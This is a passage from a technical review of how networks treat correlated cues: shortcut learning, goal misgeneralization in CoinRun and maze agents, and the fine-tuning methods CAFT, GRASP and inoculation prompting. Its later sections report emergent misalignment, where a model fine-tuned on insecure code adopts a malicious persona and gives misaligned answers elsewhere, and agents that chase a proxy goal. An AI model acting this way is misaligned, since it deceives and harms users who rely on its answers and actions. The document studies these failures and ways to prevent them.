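| Faces | Random | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| Digits, 99.5% tied to colour | Random | 0.0% | 80.4% |
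| Digits, 100% tied to colour | Random | 0.0% | 77.3% |

The second row is weaker evidence about perfectly correlated cues than it looks, because a network trained only on ImageNet, apart from a last layer trained on these birds, reached 88.7%. The network had probably learned most of the features that the retrained layer uses before it was trained on pictures that tied bird to background. With random starting weights and 95% correlation, the result on birds is hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset of about 4,800 pictures.

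The coloured digits are a better test because that network started from random weights and never saw the cues apart. When it relied on colour, it got every picture in the worst group wrong, but with a new last layer, it got 77.3% right, compared with 20% for guessing among the five classes. However, Hermann and Lampinen found that probes could also read shape from untrained networks, so some of the shape information could have been there before training.

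Kirichenko and colleagues also tested for a similar effect by stacking an easy picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, on top of a harder one. Depending on the version, the harder picture was a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The label belonged to the bottom picture, and in some training sets the top picture always agreed with it. Networks trained on these sets from random weights relied on the top picture and got 0% accuracy on the worst group. With a new last layer, they could still classify the bottom picture well for the digits and the clothes, but not for the vehicles.

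They then trained a network on the top pictures alone and gave it a new last layer to classify the bottom ones. It reached 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on vehicles. The network trained on both halves did about as well on clothes and vehicles, and clearly better only on digits, at about 99%. So in two of the three cases with perfect correlation, the experiment doesn't show that the network trained on both halves learned the neglected cue at all. When the halves agreed in 99% or 95% of pictures, that network did better than the one trained on the top alone in all three cases, so a few pictures in which the halves disagreed were enough for it to learn something about the bottom half.

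This removes much of the apparent conflict with Hermann and Lampinen, who found that the neglected cue was harder to decode than its competitor, and sometimes harder than before training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that what remained was often enough to do the task, which can also be true of the same layer.

Retraining the last layer also has limits with natural images. In an ImageNet network that classified mainly by texture, it raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% when the whole network was trained on pictures with the texture information removed. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but leaves the network susceptible to the misleading cues.

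### When chance decides

In Scimeca and colleagues' experiment, networks trained from ten different sets of starting weights all relied on colour. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) give starting weights a much larger role in their theory of multi-view data, in which several features can each identify a class. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* proposes that a single network learns only some of these features, and that which ones it learns depends on its random starting weights.

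*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020) proves that networks trained on the same multi-view data from different random seeds all fit the training set perfectly, but each has an error on new pictures close to half of a certain value μ. Averaging the outputs of enough networks brings the error down to at most 0.01μ. This is what one would expect if each network learned one of two features and failed on pictures that show only the other. A new network trained to copy the averaged outputs also has an error of at most 0.01μ. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) describes this as forcing the new network to learn additional features from the group.

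Real networks behave similarly. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, separately trained copies of one network averaged 71.7% accuracy, with a spread of only 0.4 points. Averaging the outputs of ten copies gave 76.9%, and a single network trained on those averaged outputs reached 73.7%. Training all ten copies jointly as one large network gave only 68.9%, so size alone doesn't explain the gain. The copies were about equally accurate but made different mistakes, which fits the idea that they had learned different features. We can't tell from the accuracies which features each copy learned, or whether a copy lacked the other features or just didn't use them.

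The two results are compatible if chance matters mainly when the cues are about equally easy. Colour was so much easier than shape that no starting weights reversed the order. The starting weights would matter more for two features of similar difficulty, such as two distinctive parts of the same object. Hermann and Lampinen kept the starting weights fixed across their experiments, so their results can't show how much the order depends on them.

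### Cues that a network has to build

Whether a neglected cue stays readable may depend on how easy it is. In the networks with 32 binary inputs, linear probes on the last hidden layer could read the easy cue fairly well even when it didn't predict the label, but could read the hard cue reliably only when the network was using it. A nonlinear probe trained on 2,048 examples hardly did better, so the hard cue was not simply there in a form that a linear probe misses.

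A probe could recover any one of the inputs behind the hard cue with about 80% accuracy, whether or not the cue was useful. The network had passed on much of the information in these inputs but had not combined it into the cue.

The results with stacked pictures fit this distinction. A network that has learned to tell a 0 from a 1 has detectors for strokes and edges, which also help to tell a 7 from a 9 or a coat from a dress. These detectors help much less with cars and trucks, and in that case the neglected cue was hard to recover when the two cues were perfectly correlated.

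## Do game-playing agents represent the intended goal and its stand-in separately?

Game-playing agents face the same problem as image classifiers when two cues always occur together in training, as the coin and the right-hand end of the level do in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate what trained agents do when such cues are separated. They use the term goal misgeneralization for a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to reach something other than the intended goal, usually a stand-in that coincided with the goal in training.

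### Moved coins and moved cheese

The agent is a network whose shared layers feed two outputs. The actor chooses the next action, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come, which guides the actor's training. The researchers trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. In all of these levels, the coin was next to a wall at the right-hand end. In the test levels, where the coin was in a random place within reach, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin.

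An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced them slightly. Armstrong and colleagues found a similarly small gap, with their standard agent getting the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent getting it in 55.50%.

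When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents ran past the coin to the end of the level about a third as often as when the coin was always at the end. More randomisation reduced this further.

In a second game, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese in a maze. An agent trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a square region in that corner, whose width they varied from 1 to 16. Agents found the cheese more often as the region grew, but they still used the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward.

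This evidence is all behavioural, so it doesn't show whether training on the 2% of levels with moved coins gave the network a coin detector or only taught the actor to use one the network already had.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for images with and without a coin, at several stages of a level. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor's stand-in for the coin was therefore "go right", while the critic's was "reach the wall". Both outputs read the same layers, so those layers must have carried information about the wall that no one could have inferred from watching the agent run.

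### A coin feature and a wall feature

*Understanding RL Vision* examined a different CoinRun agent, also trained with the coin always at the end of the level. Its network has five convolutional layers, each producing a set of channels. A channel is the grid of activations that one filter produces as it moves across the image. The researchers collected a few thousand images from the agent's play and used a standard method to summarise the channels of the third layer (called 2b) as 16 directions. They labelled each direction by looking at the parts of images that activated it most strongly.

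One direction responded to coins and another to long left-facing walls, although every level ended with both. Other directions responded to short left-facing walls, platform ends, buzzsaws and boxes. So this layer seems to represent the coin and the wall separately, even though the reward never required the agent to tell them apart. When the coin was somewhere else, the same network ignored it and ran to the end, so an agent can have a coin feature and still fail the moved-coin test.

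The researchers chose the labels by eye, from images in which the coin was in its usual place. When others repeated the analysis on levels with moved coins, several features responded to coins, but some of them also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none detected coins regardless of their surroundings. However, the repeat analysis used a slightly different version of the game. It also picked new directions from the new images, so the original coin direction may still have been active without being selected.

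*Understanding RL Vision* also traced how each feature affected the critic's estimate. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, once raised the estimate from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network falsely detected a coin there. This seems to conflict with Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin had no effect on their critic. But the training data don't determine how a critic should divide the credit between the coin and the wall. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall, with a similar effect. *Understanding RL Vision* uses this example to explain why some features had effects with an unexpected sign. The two-weight model has the same freedom when its inputs are equal, and two networks trained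 in slightly different ways could easily learn different splits.

### Tied over a level, but not in every image

The coin and the end wall occur together in each level, but not in every image. As the agent runs right, a coin to the left of the wall can come into view slightly before the wall. Part of a tall wall can also be visible while the coin is above or below the image.

The difference is larger for units that respond to only part of the image. Going by the filter sizes, a unit in layer 2b responds to a 24-by-24-pixel square of the 64-by-64 image. Many such squares contain a coin but no wall, and many others contain part of the wall but no coin, so the two are far from perfectly correlated at this layer. A unit in the next convolutional layer covers 42 by 42 pixels, and a unit in the last one can cover the whole image. The fully connected layers after that combine information from the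 whole image, where the coin and the wall nearly always appear together and predict the same reward.

This predicts that a CoinRun agent will represent the coin and the wall separately in its early layers, and may mix them or stop representing the coin in its late ones. The separate directions in layer 2b agree with the first part of the prediction. In the higher layers of the same network, the researchers found mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher. They suggest a related explanation, the diversity hypothesis, under which interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction only if the training data are diverse at that level. CoinRun randomises where other objects are, but the larger rules of the game, including where the coin is, stay the same.

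The researchers tested this hypothesis by varying the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000. With 100 levels, the agent completed about 62% of new levels, and the researchers judged only 4% to 53% of its features interpretable, depending on the run and the person judging. With 100,000 levels, it completed over 99%, and they judged 70% to 96% of its features interpretable. They caution that the ratings were subjective and that they still consider the hypothesis highly unproven. The experiment varied only the number of layouts and kept the coin at the end of every level, so it doesn't test what happens to the coin and wall features when the coin and wall vary independently.

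Another experiment bears on the late layers. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Khanh and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask for help from an expert agent trained on levels with moved coins. To see how well this could work, they trained a small decision-maker on moved-coin levels to choose, at every step, between the agent's action and the expert's. One version received the game image, and the other received the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer.

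The version given the image requested help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The version given the agent's activations requested help in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, and seemed to do so mainly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't capture the coin's existence. An anomaly detector trained on the same layer also showed no sign of detecting moved coins.

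That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Many coins were on ledges, so asking near ledges worked well, and the second version outperformed every method that had not been trained on moved coins. It may therefore have had little need to look for a weak coin signal. Trinh and colleagues also did not train a probe to read the coin from the layer or examine earlier layers. Still, the decision-maker used the coin when it could see the image, so the coin was probably much harder to read from the agent's activations than from the image.

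The two studies are compatible if the network represents the coin in its middle layers and this representation fades towards the output. But they examined different agents, and neither traced this representation through all the layers of one network.

The position of a coin in the image may matter as well. The agent is always in the centre and the level ends when it touches the coin, so during training a coin never appeared in the left half of an image. In the moved-coin test, a coin that the agent has already passed is in the left half. The filters of a convolutional layer can detect a coin anywhere, but the fully connected layers have separate weights for each position, and they had no training on coins to the left. The standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained jumped up and down forever at the end of one level, with the coin to its left. An agent that had continued learning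 on moved-coin levels, without any reward information, went back for the coin in the same situation. This result doesn't show whether the further training built new coin features or connected old ones.

In some games, the cues are much more closely correlated within each image. In Pong, the height of the opponent's paddle follows the ball's, and *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) measured a 99.6% correlation between the two while a random agent played. By the earlier calculation, a linear network would learn the difference between two equally variable cues with this correlation about 500 times more slowly than their sum. A trained agent that easily beat its opponent could not return the ball when the researchers hid the opponent. This agent depended on the opponent's paddle, but the test doesn't show whether any of its layers had merged the paddle's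 height with the ball's.

### Cheese channels in a maze agent

The most direct evidence comes from one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which they trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied this agent's network, which has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights.

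When the cheese could be anywhere, this agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. The researchers looked at about 5,000 mazes where the two routes divide. Three distances in the maze predicted which way the agent went with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the number of steps to reach it, which suggests that the agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in the image.

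A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 that were most active where the cheese was. They tested the 11 channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely action at the dividing point changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, though not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

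The researchers could also steer the agent by raising a single activation out of 32,768, which often sent it towards the matching place in the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of detecting cheese that they had not found. The edit also failed for some places, particularly those far from the route to the top-right corner.

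For a second kind of edit, the researchers subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this difference while the agent played made it much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar difference, based on how far up the top-right end of the maze reached, made the agent more likely to go to the corner. Applying both edits at once produced both effects. So later layers use the cheese and the corner differently, which meets the strictest criterion for keeping two cues separate. But adding the cheese difference did not make the agent seek cheese more often, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it avoid the corner.

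In training, the cheese was in a corner region of up to 25 squares, so heading for the corner got the maze agent close to the reward, but it had to see the cheese to find the right square. The corner and the cheese were strongly but not perfectly correlated. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that runs right gets the coin without having to find it. The maze result therefore shows that a network can represent the intended goal and its stand-in separately when the training data sometimes require both, and still follow the stand-in on some new inputs.

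### Colour channels and luck

In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents trained to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 test runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found problems with using this test as evidence of a preference for colour over shape, of the kind that image classifiers show. Shrinking the picture to 64 by 64 pixels made the line invisible about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time, and the gem was a slightly different shade of yellow from the training line.

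The researchers built a simpler version with small mazes, objects in pure colours, and shapes that remained visible in the shrunken image. This cut the training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes, so they could train over 1,000 agents. One hundred of these differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels. Most of the hundred strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

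The explanation they propose mainly concerns color rather than shape. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue. An agent can find a yellow line through the red numbers, the green numbers or both. If it relies on green, it can't detect a red line, but a green line looks like the goal.

To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents with a plain black background, then offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, and many had no strong preference. On a black background, the yellow line's red and green values are equal in every training image, as in the model with two equal inputs. That model keeps any difference in its random starting weights, and the agents' preferences also depended on the seed. The match is not exact because the walls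 and the mouse are coloured too, so training can still affect how the network treats red and green differently.

An agent's preference for green over red accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, which supports the colour explanation but leaves much of it unexplained. Agents also varied in ways that a few training runs could miss. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured only behaviour, so they don't know whether agents that followed colour had also learned to detect the line's shape. They also note that their simple mazes may not have been diverse enough for agents to learn anything more general.

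### How many levels must separate the goals?

Langosco and colleagues did not test any share of moved coins between 0% and 2%. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% in three grid-world games. In a distinguishing level, an agent that follows the stand-in can miss out on the reward. The cheese was usually in a corner of a maze in the first game and on a dish in the second. In the third, the agent collected keys to open chests, and keys were usually scarce, so collecting every key was a good strategy in most levels.

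Their theory explains why a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough to teach the intended goal. If the return from any level is between 0 and 1, and 1% of levels are distinguishing, an agent that follows the stand-in everywhere loses at most 0.01 of the average return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average return could therefore produce this agent. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Which agent training produces depends on how easily the network learns each goal.

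With standard training on randomly drawn levels, agents in the corner game and the key game followed the stand-in until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish game, 1% was enough. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish game. The 2% that worked in CoinRun falls between these thresholds, so the percentage needed varies by game.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested an alternative that chooses levels by regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's actual return. An agent that ignores moved cheese has high regret on the levels where the cheese has moved. A program called the adversary stores high-regret levels and replays them, so the agent sees levels that distinguish the goal from its stand-in more often than it would if levels were drawn at random. Training to minimize the worst-case regret is called minimax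 regret.

In the corner game, every version of this method found the cheese reliably when 1% of the original levels were distinguishing, while standard training needed 10%. The strongest version also made small edits to stored levels and used a program that computed the best possible return exactly. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. When an estimate based on the agent's own past results replaced the exact computation, the same method did worse than standard training in the key game. Agents seldom got a high return on distinguishing levels by chance, so the method underestimated the best possible return.

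These results fit the earlier argument that decoupled examples need to make up a reasonable share of training. If no levels distinguish the goal from its stand-in, replaying levels can't help. In that case, the method worked only when the adversary's edits could create such levels.

The change from one goal to the other was also gradual. For one trained agent per setting, the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze and recorded where the agent found it. As the share of distinguishing levels rose, the agent found the cheese in more places. An agent may therefore have learned to go for the cheese in one part of the maze while still heading for the corner in another. An average score would not show this.

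### Inside these agents, what is still untested

None of these studies has compared a layer's activations for a coin without a wall and a wall without a coin in an agent that never saw the two apart. A probe for each cue, trained on such images at every layer, would show at which layer, if any, the coin can no longer be decoded. The same probes would also have to be run on an untrained network as a control, because Hermann and Lampinen could decode so much from untrained image networks.

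Langosco and colleagues' 15 maze agents allow a clean comparison because each was trained with a different size of cheese region, from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares. Mini and colleagues compared the behaviour of all 15 but mainly looked for cheese channels in the agent with the 5 by 5 region. For the agent with the 1 by 1 region, the cheese was always in the corner during training. If that agent's layers also have cheese channels, it fails to go to moved cheese because of how later layers use them. If they don't, editing cheese channels can't redirect it to the cheese, though an earlier layer might still distinguish the cheese.

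Nobody has examined the internal representations of the agents trained with minimax regret or those that saw moved coins in 2% of levels. The extra levels might add a feature for the goal, or only change how the actor weighs features that standard training had already produced. If they mostly change the actor, researchers might be able to repair an existing agent by retraining its last layers on a few levels that distinguish the goal from its stand-in, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with image classifiers.

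## Do cues tied together only in fine-tuning stay separate in a pretrained model?

Suppose every nurse in a fine-tuning set is a woman and every professor is a man. A language model's pretraining text also includes male nurses and female professors, so the model may have formed separate directions for gender and profession before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could merge these directions, or leave them in place and make the model's answers depend on both.

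A small calculation suggests that merging is unlikely. Suppose a coin shifts a pretrained layer's output one unit east and a wall shifts it one unit north, and the layer is then fine-tuned on data in which the two always occur together. If their inputs to the layer are equal in size, gradient descent changes the weights for both by the same amount. If that change adds one unit east and one unit north to each cue's shift, a coin alone now puts the output at (2, 1) and a wall alone at (1, 2), which are as far apart as before. But the cosine of the angle between them has risen from 0 to 0.8, and a change of five units in each direction would raise it to 0.98. Someone who measured only the cosine might conclude that fine-tuning had merged the cues.

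Weight decay would bring the two points together, but fine-tuning is usually too short for that. With a step size of 0.00005 and a decay setting of 0.01, both common choices, weight decay shrinks the weights by about 0.04% over 750 steps. Many researchers also fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. Weight decay then shrinks only the addition, which pulls the model back towards its pretrained state.

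This argument doesn't cover later layers, where the cues no longer arrive as separate, equal numbers. Kirichenko and colleagues provide some evidence about those layers. They found that fine-tuning a pretrained network on bird pictures with perfectly correlated cues hardly changed how well a new last layer could classify the birds.

Even when the two cues have separate directions, fine-tuning can make the output depend on both. Suppose the correct output is 1 when the coin and the wall are both present, and the output weights start at zero. Each direction then ends up with a weight of 0.5. If the wall is the intended cue, removing the coin direction after training leaves an output of only 0.5 when a wall is present. Removing the coin direction throughout training instead lets the wall's weight grow to 1, which gives the correct output.

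### Profession and gender in a frozen language model

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried this kind of repair on professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. To classify profession, they trained a linear probe on the second-to-last layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, which they kept frozen.

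On a balanced test set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, the probe's answers matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession 61.9% of the time. So when the two cues disagreed, the probe followed gender about three times in four.

Marks and colleagues then applied a method they call SHIFT. They had trained sparse autoencoders on general text for each component of the model, and they narrowed the autoencoder units to 67 by estimating how much each one affected the classifier. They inspected the text that activated each of these units most strongly and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, such as one that responded to female words in biographies of women. They kept the rest, including one that responded to "RN" and "nurse". They set the 55 units to zero and, as an optional last step, retrained the probe on the same one-sided biographies.

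| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on tied biographies | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 autoencoder units | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing them and retraining the probe | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After removing 55 neurons instead | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Probe trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

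The retrained probe did about as well as one trained on balanced biographies, although its training data included no labelled male nurses or female professors. This matches the calculation with the coin and the wall, because once the gender units were gone, only profession could reduce the error. Removing neurons worked much less well, even though the researchers chose them using the balanced set, which gave this method an unfair advantage. Gender and profession seem to be separated along directions that span many neurons.

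The classifier had two cues available because Pythia and the autoencoders had both learned from general text, where gender and profession vary. The researchers then judged which cue it should use. Because the language model was frozen, the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning the whole model on these biographies would have kept the cues separate.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated SHIFT with autoencoders specialised for rarer concepts. Compared with general autoencoders, these raised accuracy on the worst group from 76.0% to 88.5% before retraining, but only from 89.0% to 89.5% after it. The general autoencoders had therefore failed to capture part of a distinction present in the frozen model.

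Other researchers turned SHIFT into a test of the autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated it, and *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of autoencoder tests, includes a version. The score is the fraction of the accuracy gap between the biased and balanced probes that is closed by removing units. For the profession accuracies in the table, it would be (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. One automated version chooses which units to remove using a second probe trained to predict the misleading cue, so it needs labels for that cue, unlike the original method.

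This score has turned out to be a poor guide to which autoencoders best separate correlated cues. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the test five times on one autoencoder. With 500 units removed, the average score was 0.351, and two autoencoders would have to differ by 0.086 to be reliably distinguished by a single run of each. At that setting, the score also fell as autoencoders trained. On artificial data with known features, worse autoencoders scored higher when many units were removed. These problems don't affect the result on biographies, which Marks and colleagues measured directly as accuracy.

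### Traits that occur together in the model's answers

In language models, fine-tuning often ties together traits of the output instead of cues in the input. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. A model they fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about ethics or personal advice. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues attribute this to how the training data was made. Betley and colleagues had asked another model for code with hidden vulnerabilities, as if a malicious author were concealing them, so every example combined insecure code with a malicious persona. When Betley and colleagues asked for the same kind of code in an educational setting, the fine-tuned model did not become broadly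 misaligned.

An image classifier can fit its labels with colour and ignore shape, but a model trained on these examples has to reproduce both traits to fit them. The data don't determine when each trait should appear. The model could adopt the persona only when it writes code, or in everything it writes.

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025 to try to stop the persona from spreading. As Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe it, CAFT starts from a direction labelled as carrying the unwanted concept, found with PCA in one version and a sparse autoencoder in another. During fine-tuning, it removes this direction from the model's main stream of activations, so later layers have to fit the examples without it. This is the same step as removing the coin direction throughout training.

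In the insecure code case, 4.0% of coherent answers to general questions were misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning. The PCA version of CAFT reduced this to 0.5%, and the autoencoder version reduced it to 2.4%. On coding prompts, the share of insecure code fell from 93.9% to 84.8% with the PCA version and 87.3% with the autoencoder version. The persona and the task were therefore largely but not completely separable.

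### Blocking a change in the weights

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that CAFT requires someone to know the unwanted concept in advance, and that removing the concept's direction also removes any legitimate use the pretrained model made of it. Their alternative, GRASP, restricts how the weights can change and leaves the activations alone.

It begins with an ordinary LoRA fine-tune. The change in each weight table can be broken into patterns, each of which reads one direction v in the layer's input, writes one direction u to its output, and has a strength called its singular value. The researchers keep only the strongest pattern from each table and discard the rest of the fine-tune. They then start again from the pretrained model. At every step they replace the gradient g with

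g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the stored pattern the gradient contains. The model keeps whatever it already did along this pattern, but fine-tuning can't add to it.

Adam rescales gradients after this subtraction, so the weight change could still include some of the pattern. To check, the researchers measured the pattern's size relative to the whole weight change in one model. The ratio was 0.718 on average in the ordinary fine-tune and 0.015 with GRASP.

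The theory behind GRASP treats each example's gradient as an unwanted part plus a task part. It assumes that the unwanted part is the same pattern in every example, varying only in size, as might happen if one persona ran through the whole dataset. It also assumes that the task part is spread over many patterns of similar strength, since insecure code, for instance, includes many kinds of vulnerability. The third assumption is that the unwanted part is much larger than the task part on average. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this holds because the pretrained model gives low probability to coding answers coming from a malicious author, and low-probability examples produce large gradients.

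If S is the average size of the unwanted part, T the size of the average task part and r the number of task patterns, the overlap between the recovered pattern and the true one is at least

1 − 2T/(S√r)

minus a noise term that shrinks as the dataset grows. An overlap of 1 would be perfect. If the unwanted part is five times as large as the task part and the task has 25 patterns, the guarantee is 0.92. If the two parts are equally large and the task has four patterns, it is zero.

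The table gives the results on insecure code for a model with 32 billion weights. The third column counts all answers to general questions, including incoherent ones.

| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers | Misaligned, all answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tune | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | not reported | 84.8% |
| CAFT with sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | not reported | 87.3% |
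| Labelled direction, 1 pass through the data | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 passes | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP produced no misaligned answers in 800, consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. Its advantage over CAFT in keeping the task was clear only after a third pass. The rows for the labelled direction use the same subtraction, but take the unwanted direction from a comparison of misaligned and aligned answers. After two passes, the misalignment had partly returned, and the researchers think the model had found new directions for the persona. A single labelled direction evidently did not cover every way this model could represent the persona.

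In a second test, they fine-tuned a much smaller model on 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong medical advice. GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.5% (about 20 of 800) to 0.6% (about 5). On medical questions, the model's adherence to the style of the training data stayed at 2.28 out of 5. Removing the direction from the activations only after training reduced misalignment to 0.3%, but adherence fell to 1.18 and the model refused 65 of the 800 questions. This is what one would expect if the answers had come to depend on that direction during training.

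The last test used 3,407 Reddit documents about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and 30% neutral, so political slant and topic were not perfectly correlated. On unrelated political topics, the probability of a right-leaning response rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.397 with GRASP. The substance of the model's financial advice scored 0.99 out of 5 with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning. The pretrained model had scored 1.69, so both methods made it worse at the task it was being trained on.

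### Is the unwanted trait one large update?

GRASP assumes that the strongest pattern in the weight change is the unwanted trait, and this requires the pattern to be much larger than everything else combined. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report that the strongest pattern accounted for 60.2% of the variance in the weight change for medical advice and 63.4% for the political data, averaged over the places where LoRA changed the model. If these figures refer to squared strengths, as is usual, the pattern was only about 1.2 or 1.3 times as large as everything else combined.

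We can also put the measured strengths into the theorem, whose proof needs only the strength of the strongest task pattern. Ignoring noise, the guaranteed overlap is 1 − 2r, where r is the strength of the strongest task pattern divided by that of the unwanted pattern. The strongest pattern was on average 2.3 times as strong as the second for medical advice and 2.8 times for the political data. If the strongest pattern is the unwanted trait and the second belongs to the task, the guaranteed overlaps are about 0.13 and 0.29. At the most favourable place in the medical model, where the strongest pattern was 7 times as strong as the second, the guarantee is 0.71. The true overlap may be much higher than these minimums, but the theorem doesn't explain why GRASP worked as well as it did.

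The theorem also treats the weight change as a plain sum of gradients. In real training, the persona's gradients shrink once the model has learned to predict it, while the harder parts of the task keep producing gradients. The experiments used Adam, which also evens out large and small gradients.

We can't identify the persona from the patterns' strengths alone, since a task that consisted mainly of one habit would also produce a dominant pattern. The model's behaviour is better evidence. Blocking the strongest pattern in the coding model removed the misalignment but reduced insecure code by less than two percentage points, so that pattern can't have contributed much to the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also cite Soligo and colleagues (2025), who found that a single direction governs emergent misalignment across several fine-tunes. The medical case is less clear, because giving subtly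 wrong advice is itself a misaligned habit, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate it from the wider misalignment.

The assumption should fail when both traits are simple. Suppose every answer in the fine-tuning data is in Spanish and in capital letters. If both traits respond to the same input direction v, and one adds u₁ to the output while the other adds u₂, their updates sum to (u₁ + u₂)vᵀ. This is a single pattern, so blocking it would suppress both traits. The pretrained model can produce either trait without the other, but the two can't be separated using the weight change alone.

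### Naming a trait in the training data

Adding a short instruction to the training examples can keep a model from learning one of two habits that always appear together, while it still learns the other. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to simple maths questions, all rewritten in Spanish and in capitals. The model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated questions. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in every example, then tested without it, answered in English, still often in capitals. When the training instruction was "You always capitalize your responses" instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

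Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes one trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to learn it as a general habit. For example, if the model gives a 1% probability to starting its answer in Spanish without the instruction and 95% with it, the probability of a wrong answer falls from 99% to 5%. As in gradient starvation, the update shrinks with that probability, so it is about 20 times smaller. Capitals remain as improbable as before, so the update towards them stays large. GRASP also relies on surprise, but it uses a large update to find the unwanted trait, while inoculation makes that update small.

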